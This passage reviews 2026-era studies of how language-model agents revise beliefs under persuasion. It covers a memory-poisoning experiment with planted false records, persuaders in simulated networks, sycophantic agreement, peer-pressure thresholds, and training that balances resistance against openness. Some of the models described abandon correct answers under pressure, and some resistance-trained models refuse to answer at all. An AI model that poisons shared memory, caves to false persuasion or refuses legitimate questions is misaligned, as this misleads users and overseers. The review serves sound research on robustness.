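Shared memories often contain contradictions, and many systems resolve them before any agent sees them, for example by keeping only the newest record. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, compared this approach with showing agents the conflicting records, using a system called DebateGraph. It stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ana, lives in, Lisbon". Two records conflict if they give the same subject different objects for a relation that should have only one. DebateGraph ranks conflicting records mainly by whether they are still valid and how recent they are, then by a trust score and the number of sources. It passes either the top record alone or the whole ranked set to three debating agents, all running on gpt-oss-120b.

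For each of 122 questions about long conversations, Khan and colleagues planted a false record dated 30 days after the true one, so that recency favoured the false one. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. Showing the agents the whole set raised the score from 0.116 to 0.456 (95 per cent interval for the gain, 0.267 to 0.414). The agents gave the planted answer on 7 questions, down from 22. The two versions used almost the same number of tokens.

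The effect was much smaller in the first measurement. The software considered at most 40 candidate records per question, chosen without regard to the question's content, so most of the planted contradictions never reached the agents. The team then raised the limit to 200 and reported both sets of results.

| Attacked questions | Limit of 40 | Limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted record retrieved, in a sample of 51 | 12 | 40 |
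| Gain in F1 from showing conflicts | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Planted answer given, top record only | 5 of 51 | 22 of 122 |
| Planted answer given, whole set | 3 of 51 | 7 of 122 |

Khan and colleagues say the limit had made the effect look eight times smaller. That figure compares the 0.340 with a gain of 0.043 over all 100 questions in the first test, but about half of those questions had no planted record. For the questions that had one, the factor is four. Correcting the limit is still important, because an experiment can't measure how agents handle a contradiction they never see.

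It also made two other features of the system look worse. One was a gate that admitted new records according to how well they connected with facts already in the store. The planted falsehoods always named things already in the store, but only 53 per cent of the true answers did, so the gate rated the falsehoods above truths appearing for the first time. With the higher limit, the gate lowered the F1 score by 0.075. A filter that favours familiar information can make an agent less responsive to new evidence without protecting it from well-constructed falsehoods.

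The main comparison shows that displaying a conflict works better than trusting the newest record when an attacker controls the dates. It is weaker evidence about other ways of choosing between conflicting records. The agents may have recognised the falsehood from its source, since the display named each record's writer and the planted records came from someone outside the debate. In a second test, on encyclopedia passages, the gain was 0.032, with an interval that included zero, although it was clearer (0.111) on questions where the agents saw a conflict. Placing the entire conversation in the prompt remained more accurate than any form of retrieval, but used about 13 times as many tokens.

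### Better answers and better belief revision

A memory design can raise accuracy without improving how agents revise their beliefs. Suppose agents answer 60 of 100 questions correctly before a debate, and three memory designs each raise the total to 66.

| Design | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 66 |
| B | 6 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66 |
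| C | 24 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 66 |

Agents with design A rarely change their answers, while agents with design C give up 40 per cent of their correct ones. Agents with design C would be much easier to persuade, and those with design A would be much harder to correct. Jin and colleagues' counts of changed answers show this difference, which final accuracy cannot. But the counts cover only questions on which the majority began wrong, so they don't show whether a mistaken minority changes its answers when the majority is right.

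Even those counts leave out any loss of confidence that doesn't change the answer. None of the three recent studies tracked a stance on a scale from message to message, or compared hearing one argument five times with hearing five different arguments. The Belief Engine study did track stances, and in it, giving self-updating agents their stored arguments barely changed the final gap between their stances.

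In DebateGraph, the agents often had no earlier belief to revise, because they learned about the conversation from the retrieved records. The older record was also the true one in every planted conflict. An agent that always trusted the older record would have resisted every attack, but it would also keep saying that Ana lives in Lisbon after she had moved. To test revision, an experiment would need to mix planted falsehoods with true corrections that look equally recent and come from equally familiar sources, and score the agents on both.

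## Experiments on networks of agents

An agent in a network may hear a claim from the agent that started it, from a neighbour that passed it on, or not at all. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks which of these happens in 4,400 simulated discussions.

The researchers took the follower links of five small Twitter networks, with 18 to 42 accounts each, and replaced every account with a language-model agent. In half of the runs, the most-followed agent was a persuader that spent ten rounds arguing for one of 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections". In the other half, a second persuader, some distance away in the network, argued against the statement. Both persuaders were committed agents. The remaining agents, the listeners, could post, comment, share, like, follow others or do nothing. The researchers ran every combination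 of statement, network and number of persuaders twice with each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

After each round, the software gave every listener a stance probe with seven possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It computed the stance from the answers' probabilities, as Brockers and colleagues do, but on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also measured the model prior for every statement.

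### One persuader against two

With one persuader, the listeners' average stance generally moved away from the model prior and towards the persuader's. It ended much closer to the prior when there were two persuaders, as one would expect if their opposing messages largely cancelled out. On GPT-4o, 53.4 per cent of listeners facing one persuader moved at least 0.10 towards its stance and ended on its side. Adding the second persuader raised the share of listeners that ended opposed to the statement from 4.5 to 25.5 per cent.

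The model prior also limited a lone persuader's influence. Both GPT models initially leaned against statements about cultural norms, such as "Children should always defer to their parents' decisions", and ten rounds of one-sided advocacy did not bring the average opinion up to neutral.

The results for one persuader and two are not fully comparable, because the listeners started from different positions. Each listener's instructions gave it a stance based on how close it was to a persuader in the network. With one persuader, these stances ranged from "no strong opinion" to strong agreement, so no listener began as an opponent. With two, they ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so some of the extra opposition at the end was already present at the start.

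A smaller test of 32 runs on the two GPT models gives better evidence that listeners follow what a persuader argues. The researchers reversed four of the statements and changed nothing else. With two persuaders, GPT-4o's average change went from +0.043 to −0.085, and GPT-4.1's from +0.093 to −0.141. With one persuader, GPT-4.1's average change also reversed direction, but GPT-4o's only fell from +0.056 to +0.008, which the researchers attribute to an extreme model prior.

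Many stances also went back and forth. The researchers call a stance's path a "tug of war" if it starts near neutral and reverses direction at least twice. With two persuaders, 57.8 per cent of GPT-4o's paths were tugs of war, about three times the share with one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 69.6 per cent. These figures probably overstate the conflict. A path qualified even if its total movement over ten rounds was only 0.10, so small random fluctuations could count. The runs with two persuaders also started many listeners near neutral, which the label requires. Still, if stances keep reversing, the final one depends partly on when the experiment stops.

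### Dense and sparse networks

One of the five networks was much denser than the others, with 65 per cent of all possible links compared with 10 to 26 per cent. The table shows the share of listeners whose stance rose by at least 0.10. A rise is a move towards the persuader who supported the statement.

| Model | One persuader, dense | One persuader, sparse | Two persuaders, dense | Two persuaders, sparse |
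|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 73.9% | 64.4% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.4% | 70.2% | 48.6% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 68.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% |

In denser networks, agents moved less towards a lone persuader, but when there were two persuaders, they moved more towards the supporter. The researchers suggest that discussion among peers in a dense network outweighs a single persuader's influence, while with two competing persuaders the many links reinforce whichever side takes the lead.

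A simpler explanation fits the first half of the result. In the dense network, almost every listener was close to the lone persuader, so the instructions made almost all of them agree somewhat or strongly from the start. A listener that starts at 0.9 has to reach 1.0 to count as having moved, so the percentages may be low because most listeners had little room to rise.

This ceiling would not explain the higher percentages with two persuaders. But a single dense network can differ from the others in many ways besides density, including where its best-connected agents are placed. The effect should be tested on several dense networks, with starting stances assigned at random.

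### Direct messages and relays

The software logged every post a listener saw, so the researchers could estimate how much the listener's stance changed with each additional message. They distinguished messages sent directly by a persuader from *relayed* ones, which reached the listener through another listener who sided with that persuader at the time. The table gives the estimated change per message in the runs with two persuaders.

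| Message | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, for the statement | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, against | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Relayed, for | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Relayed, against | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |

The effect per message is tiny, but each listener saw about 50 direct messages from each side. The researchers estimate that together these shifted the listener's stance by 0.16 to 0.26 in favour and 0.22 to 0.32 against. The signs of the direct-message effects were the same for every model and in all 11 subject areas, and they did not change after adjustment for listener, round, network, topic and the listener's previous stance.

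The evidence that relayed messages have an influence is weaker. Relayed opposition had a negative association on all four models, but the association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for network and topic, and became significant again only when they also adjusted for the previous stance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model on which a relayed message appeared to have as much influence as a direct one. If that result holds up, monitoring only the persuader would miss much of its influence.

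With one persuader, the number of messages barely predicted how far stances shifted. All estimates were within 0.0009 of zero, even though these runs produced the largest shifts. The first few messages may have caused most of the shift, with later ones adding little, and GPT-4o's averages do rise early and then level off. Much of the shift may instead have had another cause. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because all 4,400 runs included a persuader.

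The estimates also provide little information about repetition, because they are based on the assumption that the fiftieth message moves a listener as much as the first, and they do not distinguish new arguments from old ones. The researchers also did not assign messages at random, so a listener that is already changing sides may start following the persuader and see more of its posts.

### Shifts that never appear in the text

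Listeners rarely wrote that they had changed their minds. Of their messages, 0.18 per cent contained an outright reversal, 0.11 per cent a hardening of position and 12.4 per cent a softening. Much of the movement in their opinions was visible only through the probe.

The researchers also labelled messages by six common persuasion principles, such as appeals to authority or to what other people think. By the second or third round, 94 per cent of listeners' messages shared at least one principle with an earlier message from a persuader. Some overlap would be expected by chance, because there are only six labels, a message can have several of them, and about three quarters of persuaders' messages had the most common one.

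Persuaders' private plans were also an unreliable guide to their messages. They planned to appeal to the views of others in 84.8 per cent of messages but did so in only 49.6 per cent.

The gap between probe and text resembles the one Huang and colleagues found, where agents accepted a false answer in private more often than they endorsed it in public. However, this experiment probed listeners with their current feed in view and did not test whether their stance would persist without it. A listener might score 0.7 with a persuader's posts in view and return to 0.5 once the posts were removed.

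### A pull towards the model's own position

Probine and colleagues estimated how much each component of the classical models contributes in a network without designated persuaders. In each run, 30 agents posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control on a randomly generated network. Separately for Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, they fitted eight combinations of neighbour influence, stubbornness, homophily and a built-in lean to some of the runs, then used them to predict the others.

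Adding the lean reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81 to 88 per cent for Llama and by 56 to 66 per cent for Qwen. Gemma's reduction fell between theirs, except on climate change, where the simpler models were already accurate and the lean made the prediction slightly worse. Stubbornness and homophily hardly improved the predictions.

If agents influence each other evenly, averaging brings them closer together without changing the group's average. Stubbornness also holds the average in place, because it pulls each agent back to its starting stance. Neither mechanism can explain a group whose average drifts from, say, −0.5 to 0.7, whatever weights the researchers choose. The lean can, because it pulls every agent in the same direction.

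In the fitted equation, the neighbour terms cancel out of the group's average, which settles at

$$\bar z^*=\frac{\lambda_0\,\bar z(0)+\lambda_b\,b}{\lambda_0+\lambda_b}$$

Here $\bar z(0)$ is the average starting stance, $\lambda_0$ is its weight, and $\lambda_b$ is the weight of the lean towards *b*. The last two columns of the table show the results of this formula for three of the nine sets of fitted values.

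| Model and topic | Neighbours' weight | $\lambda_0$ | $\lambda_b$ | *b* | Average after a start at −0.5 | Average after a start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.172 | 0.002 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Two groups that start on opposite sides end up with almost the same opinion. The weight of the starting stance was at most 0.04 for every model and topic, even though the software reminded agents of that stance every time they wrote.

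A model's strong lean toward one position can look like belief persistence. If two Llama agents discussing gun control start at 0.85 and −0.85, and all their neighbours are fixed at −1, then with the fitted values the first settles at 0.83 and the second at 0.63. Someone who observed only the first agent would call it stubborn, but the second switches sides even though none of its neighbours argued for the other side. Both agents are drawn toward the position that the model favours, so an experiment on persistence has to start agents on each side of the question.

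Probine and colleagues warn that the fitted lean may reflect the prompt, typical wording on a topic and the scoring method as well as the model prior. For example, if the scorer rated finished posts as more favourable than the instructions that set the starting stance, the fit would show a pull towards support even if no agent had changed its position. The runs with two persuaders in the previous experiment provide some independent support for the role of the prior, because they ended near a prior that the researchers had measured separately. The lean barely improved predictions of how widely the agents' opinions would spread.

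In Probine and colleagues' experiments, neighbours mattered much less than persuaders did in the Twitter networks. For several combinations of model and topic, an equation with no social influence gave the best predictions. But the persuaders posted every round to win people over, from the best-connected position in the network, while Probine and colleagues' agents only defended their own views. The studies also used different models, and one team scored public posts while the other used a private probe.

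### Tests of averaging and social learning

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents exchanged written opinions for 80 rounds on subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work. The researchers set the weight each agent should give its own previous opinion at either 60 or 80 per cent, and told it to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. Another model scored every message.

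DeGroot's model makes one prediction about how fast a group agrees and another about where it ends up. The time for disagreement to halve should be

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|}$$

rounds, where $|\lambda_2|$ is the factor by which the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement shrinks in each round. For Ana, Ben and Carl, that factor was one half, so their disagreement halved every round. At 0.9 it would take 6.6 rounds. The times that Yazici and colleagues measured in 110 runs closely matched the formula.

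The model failed to predict where the agents' opinions would end up. The agents came close to consensus, with an average final standard deviation of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the consensus was typically 0.32 away from the predicted value. The model correctly predicted whether final opinions would be for, neutral or against 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when a large majority began on the other side.

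Probine and colleagues' equation shows how a prediction can be right about how fast agents converge but wrong about the opinion they converge on. Suppose disagreement shrinks by a factor of 0.85 per round, and each agent also gives 3 per cent of its weight to a shared lean. The lean only shortens the time for disagreement to halve from 4.3 to 3.6 rounds, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. After 80 rounds, however, the group's original average retains just 9 per cent of its influence (0.97^80 ≈ 0.09), so the lean largely determines the final opinion.

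The match in speed also partly tests whether the agents followed instructions. When Yazici and colleagues left the numerical weights out of the prompts, the final disagreement doubled to 0.165.

A second team at the same Swiss university, EPFL, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different model. Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, had groups of 12 and 23 agents work out which of three films a series of clues described. The correct film was always *Pulp Fiction*, and a clue might be a word such as "crime". In each of 15 rounds, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b went through two steps:

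1. It received a new clue and revised its probabilities for the three films.
2. It read its neighbours' probabilities and revised its own again.

The theory under test models the first step with Bayes' theorem and the second as an average of the log odds of the agent and its neighbours. If an agent has odds of 4 to 1 for *Pulp Fiction* and reads one neighbour at even odds, it moves to 2 to 1. If the neighbour is also at 4 to 1, the agent stays there. Averaging limits double counting, but, as in Akbar and colleagues' belief layer, agreement adds no confidence even when the agents had separate clues.

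The agents' beliefs closely followed the path the theory predicted and did not move further from it over time. In both networks, beliefs concentrated on the right film, even though some of the second network's clues belonged to the wrong film.

The task favoured the theory in several ways. Agents read probabilities instead of arguments, so they had no arguments to interpret. They started with equal probabilities for every film, which removed any initial preference. New evidence kept arriving and mostly pointed to the correct film, so many other sensible rules would have reached the same endpoint. The theory's match with the agents' probabilities along the way is therefore more informative than its match at the end. Firsova and colleagues had also used the same model to rate how strongly each clue by itself pointed to each film, so the theory's predictions were based on the model's own ratings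 of the evidence.

Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, found that a group's consensus can depend on which kinds of models are in it. They ran 1,280 simulations about what medicines are for, in which each agent read a summary of its neighbours' beliefs before updating its own. When all the agents were general-purpose models, simple equations in which beliefs tend to persist reproduced the group's outcome. Adding specialist models that the team had fine-tuned more than doubled the shift in consensus. With specialists in the group, predicting the outcome required knowing the mix of beliefs in the whole population, and predicting an individual's next belief required knowing which kind of agent it was. Giving agents different personas changed how individuals revised their beliefs but had little effect on the consensus, so giving one model 20 personas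 is a poor substitute for using several models.

| Study | Agents | Subject | What agents read | Performance of the classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | 20 | Contested topics | Written opinions | Right speed, wrong endpoint |
| Probine and colleagues | 30 | Contested topics | Written posts | Poor without a lean |
| Firsova and colleagues | 12 and 23 | Identifying a film | Probabilities | Close match |
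| Savcisens and colleagues | General-purpose models only | Uses of medicines | Summaries of beliefs | Adequate |
| Savcisens and colleagues | Mixed with specialists | Uses of medicines | Summaries of beliefs | Inadequate without the mix of beliefs and agents' identities |

Group size does not explain the disagreement, since Firsova and colleagues' larger group had more agents than Yazici and colleagues' groups. The subject and format of the messages are more plausible explanations. The classical models did worst where agents wrote prose about questions on which the underlying language model already leans one way. No study has varied subject and format separately, for instance by having agents exchange only numbers about gun control.

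### Agreement with either version of a claim

Agents can have a bias unrelated to the subject they are discussing. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents discuss the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. They chose it because it has no scientific answer. At each step, one agent argued for its opinion, and another accepted, rejected or ignored it. A listener that accepted moved one place along a seven-point scale of agreement. The agents ran on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B.

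The groups came to agree with the statement under discussion, whether it was that the ship is the same or that the ship is different. In the runs that began with opinions spread evenly over the scale, disagreement and neutrality soon disappeared with both models and both wordings. The two statements contradict each other, so the groups cannot have been moving towards a favoured answer to the puzzle.

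The models reached similar outcomes in different ways. Mistral agents were more likely to accept an opinion the more it agreed with the statement, and they resisted even mild disagreement. Llama agents accepted almost any opinion, including strong disagreement. The preprint called this behavior sycophancy. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), describes it as selective persuasion in which listeners prefer the more agreeable view. That description fits Mistral better than Llama.

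Brockers and colleagues needed to ask about both a statement and its negation, because either wording alone would have suggested that the models had a view about ships. The groups in Yazici and colleagues' study turned against Bitcoin, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain every drift in opinion. It could still explain part of the movement towards a lone persuader in the Twitter networks, where the statement was nearly always in its original form.

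The agents also often repeated themselves. When opinions were spread evenly at the start, 55 to 72 per cent of the persuading sentences were unique. When everyone began at one extreme or the other, only 21 to 23 per cent of Mistral's sentences were unique. The group had therefore already heard much of what the listeners accepted.

### Peer pressure and thresholds

In all the averaging models, a small increase in pressure produces a small change in opinion. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found a sharper response in Gemini 1.5 Flash. They asked the model a yes-or-no question, told it which answer it had supposedly given before, and told it what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite answer. The prompt contained no arguments. They varied the percentage in steps of ten percentage points and repeated each case 30 times.

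The chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low under mild disagreement, climbed steeply within a narrow range and then levelled off near 100 per cent. The table shows the level of disagreement at which the model switched half the time on questions about green energy. Each row covers a different kind of question, such as whether the model values green energy or intends to support it.

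| Kind of question | From yes to no | From no to yes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |

GPT-4o mini was much easier to sway. In a repeat of the experiment with the economics questions, it generally switched when 40 to 50 per cent of its peers disagreed with it. But like Gemini, it needed extreme disagreement to move from no to yes on attitudes.

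Mehdizadeh and Hilbert relate the differences between directions to human tendencies such as giving bad news more weight than good. The wording of the questions may explain the differences instead. One question about attitudes reads, "Is your feeling toward green energy positive because of its financial benefits?" Someone who likes green energy for climate reasons should answer no. If the model's prior favors no, moving the model away from that answer will take more pressure than moving it back, as the lean in Probine and colleagues' equation would predict.

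A steep curve does not show that a model is ignoring evidence either. Suppose a Bayesian agent is 80 per cent confident in its answer and assumes that each of its ten peers is independently right 60 per cent of the time. If six peers disagree and four agree, its confidence falls to 64 per cent. If seven disagree, it falls to 44 per cent, and the agent should switch. The curve jumps because the agent has to express a gradual change in confidence as a yes or a no. However, the calculation assumes that the peers are independent, and ten copies of one model are not.

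These individual thresholds help explain how groups behave. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 100 Gemini agents on ten different networks and asked them the question about financial benefits. In their separate measurements, agents switched from yes to no on this question at 55 per cent disagreement, and from no to yes at 95 per cent. When 80 per cent of agents began with no, every network reached consensus in about four or five rounds. This fits the thresholds, because the typical yes agent faced 80 per cent disagreement and needed only 55 per cent to switch.

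When 80 per cent of agents began with yes, the result depended on the network. When every agent was connected to every other, none of the ten runs reached consensus. Each agent that answered no saw about 80 per cent of the others disagree, short of the 95 per cent it needed to switch, and each agent that answered yes saw about 20 per cent disagree. In a lattice, where agents are connected only to those nearby, all ten runs reached consensus, in 4.8 rounds on average. The mix of answers in small neighbourhoods varies by chance, so some agents that answered no would have found themselves almost alone and switched, leaving others more isolated. A dense network can thus protect a minority because every agent sees about the same mix of answers.

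### Committed minorities

Thresholds also change what a committed minority can achieve. In Akbar and colleagues' belief layer, every update is a weighted average, so the majority shifts smoothly as the minority grows, with no tipping point. The table compares this with a threshold rule in a large group, where each ordinary agent looks at ten randomly chosen peers in every round and answers no if at least six of them do. Committed agents always answer no, and everyone else starts with yes. The table shows ordinary agents' final answers under the threshold rule and their final belief in "no" under the belief layer, with a prior strength of 4, a forgetting factor of 0.7 and a starting belief of 0.

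| Committed share of the group | Ordinary agents answering no, threshold rule | Ordinary agents' belief in "no", belief layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 25% | 3% | 0.17 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.25 |

Under the threshold rule, the tipping point is about 28 per cent committed agents, although an individual switches only after seeing 60 per cent disagreement. A few agents happen to draw samples with enough committed peers to make them switch early, which makes others more likely to reach the threshold. When 30 per cent of agents are committed, the whole group switches within 15 rounds. Predicting how large a minority a group can withstand therefore requires knowing how many peers each agent sees as well as how one agent responds to pressure.

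In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that committed minorities of language-model agents can overturn an established convention. Their agents earned rewards for choosing the same name as a partner, so the goal was to conform. A tipping point in this game does not imply that one exists in a debate about compulsory voting, where an agent might have reasons to keep its position.

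The persuaders in the Twitter networks were also committed minorities, making up only 2 to 6 per cent of the group. They did not need to reach a tipping point to move many listeners, because they supplied arguments and held the best-connected position. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents learned only how many peers disagreed. If agents change their minds only when enough peers disagree, the group resists a few determined agents with a false claim, but it also ignores a few agents who are right.

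## Training and prompting for both resistance and openness

The simplest way to stop a persuader from overturning a model's correct answers is to train the model never to change its answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. A persuader then argues for a wrong answer to those 70 and for the right answer to the other 30. The table compares four models that start from the same answers.

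| Model | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Correct at the end | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Always adopts the persuader's answer | 0 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Changes half the time at random | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50 | 50% |
| Usually tells good challenges from bad | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 87 | 85% |

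The first model gets a perfect score for resistance and zero for correction. A test that used only false arguments would rank it first. The score in the last column is harder to inflate this way, because a model that gives way equally often to true and false claims scores 50 per cent, whether it does so rarely or often.

Huang, Kwak and An wrote a one-sided training template. In each example, someone argues for a wrong answer, and the model replies by naming the persuasion tactic, denying that it is factual evidence and repeating the correct answer. A model trained on such examples could learn to dismiss any argument against its answer as rhetoric, even a sound one.

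### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on examples of both kinds. They took them from branching conversations between two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Both models answer a trivia question separately. (When the second could see the first's answer, it generally adopted it.)
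2. They take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes separate messages that appeal to logic, emotion and credibility, and the listener writes one reply under an instruction to accept and another under an instruction to resist. Each message starts a new branch, which ends when the models agree or after four turns.
3. The software gives a message one point if its answer is correct, plus all the points of the messages that follow from it.
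4. Where two replies to the same message give different answers, the software marks the one with more points as preferred.

In one of the study's examples, the right answer is Shirley Bassey and the persuader has proposed Paul McCartney. A reply that insists on Bassey earns one point for its own answer and two for correct answers later in its branch. A reply that accepted McCartney would end the branch with no points, so the software selects the reply that resists. If the listener had started with McCartney and the persuader had argued for Bassey, the software would have selected the reply that gave way. Examples of resistance were more common, so the team discarded some to balance the two.

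The models first learned to imitate the preferred replies. They then went through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the other reply. $\pi$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the original. The quantity falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely, and the other less likely, than under the original model. The formula has no term for truth, so the choice of pairs determines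 what the model learns.

The table shows results on new trivia conversations, half of which required the model to keep a correct answer and half to correct a wrong one.

| Training | 8B model, kept | 8B model, corrected | 70B model, kept | 70B model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Acceptance only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
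| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training for both resistance and openness raised the average of the two rates from 43 to 61 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58 to 75 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Training for resistance alone left the larger model slightly worse at keeping correct answers, but its results varied widely between runs, and some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all.

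A common test of resistance did not reveal this failure. The researchers asked the 70B model trivia questions and then told it, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Without resistance or openness training, the model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 per cent. The model trained only for resistance lost 0.4 points, but its accuracy was only 43.9 per cent before the challenge. The model trained for both resistance and openness went from 73.2 to 73.4 per cent.

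Balanced training of the 70B model also helped in its debates with the untrained 8B model, by making the team's accuracy depend less on which model spoke first. The first speaker was also the first to be influenced by the other model. With two untrained models, speaking order changed the team's accuracy by 82 per cent of the initial accuracy gap between them, compared with 18 per cent after the 70B model received balanced training. A similar order effect almost disappeared on commonsense questions, which the training had not covered.

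Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then looked for what made the trained 8B model change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision 96 per cent of the time. How confident the messages sounded did not significantly improve the prediction. The model was therefore comparing both answers with what it already knew. This works for trivia because a model can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It would work less well for a new study of compulsory voting, because a model could not know the findings from training.

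### Three rounds of true and false persuasion

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested both abilities on a larger scale with DuET-PD, which they ran on nine models. The questions came from professional subjects such as law and health, and from a safety test in which the right answer is the safe one. The persuader argued for a plausible wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer otherwise. It sent three messages, each asserting its answer with one of six kinds of appeal, or with no appeal in a condition that tested repetition alone. After each message, the software repeated the question, then left the repeated question and the model's reply out of the conversation.

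The first message usually had the largest effect, and the later ones added less. The table shows what remained after the third.

| Model | Knowledge, kept | Knowledge, corrected | Safety, kept | Safety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 85% | 88% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 99% | 6% | 72% |
| Average of all nine | 21% | 93% | 48% | 54% |

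GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions began at 55.9 per cent. It fell to 27.3 per cent after three misleading messages and rose to 93.5 per cent after three corrective ones. The paper presents the 27.3 per cent as the share of correct answers the model kept, but it is a share of all the questions, including those the model got wrong at the start, and GPT-4o kept about half of its correct answers.

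Llama accepted nearly every correction and nearly every falsehood. It averaged 51 per cent on the knowledge questions, almost what a model would score if it accepted or rejected claims regardless of whether they were true, while GPT-4o averaged 67 per cent. On safety questions, however, GPT-4o rejected most valid corrections.

Better arguments did not help the models distinguish true claims from false ones. When evidence was added to bare repetition, the two GPT models corrected 86 per cent of their wrong answers, up from 78 per cent, but they also abandoned 41 per cent of their correct answers, up from 32 per cent. A language model wrote the evidence for both sides, so the models being persuaded may have had no way to check it. The seven open models abandoned 76 per cent of their correct answers after bare repetition, slightly more than after any kind of argument.

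Tan and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. The first was a prompt telling the model to consider evidence carefully, accept correct information and avoid being swayed by potentially incorrect information. The second was DPO on examples of resistance. The third, *Holistic DPO*, added examples of accepting true corrections. Both training methods used two preference pairs for each turn, one favouring a good reply to the persuader and the other favouring the correct answer when the question was asked again.

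| Remedy | Knowledge, kept | Knowledge, corrected | Safety, kept | Safety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 99% | 6% | 72% |
| Cautious prompt | 5% | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Resistance only | 93% | 14% | 99% | 1% |
| Holistic DPO | 26% | 89% | 86% | 70% |

Holistic DPO raised the average on safety questions from 39 to 78 per cent, but on knowledge questions only from 51 to 58, and there the model still gave up about three quarters of its correct answers. Safe answers probably share features that a model can learn to recognise, whereas nothing in the wording of a correct answer about contract law marks it as correct. Both kinds of training also raised the model's accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion, from 72 per cent to about 90, which fits this explanation. The test questions were new to the model, but it had seen the same kinds of appeal in training.

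### The trade-off in 2026 studies

In DuET-PD, a false claim can look exactly like a true one. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, used tests in which the model can see the difference. In the resistance test, a user suggests a wrong answer without giving a reason and asks whether the model is sure. In the correction test, the model receives a reference note with evidence for the right answer. The researchers trained four open models with DPO to resist pressure, to use evidence, or to do both, and tested each on four sets of questions.

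Training for one ability often damaged the other. On a fact-checking test, resistance training cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving in to pressure by 33 points, but it also cut its rate of using evidence by 54 points. On algebra problems, training the same model to use evidence raised its rate of using evidence by 15 points and its rate of giving in by 12 points. Qwen3 8B rarely gave in before training, but resistance training made it give in more often on all four tests.

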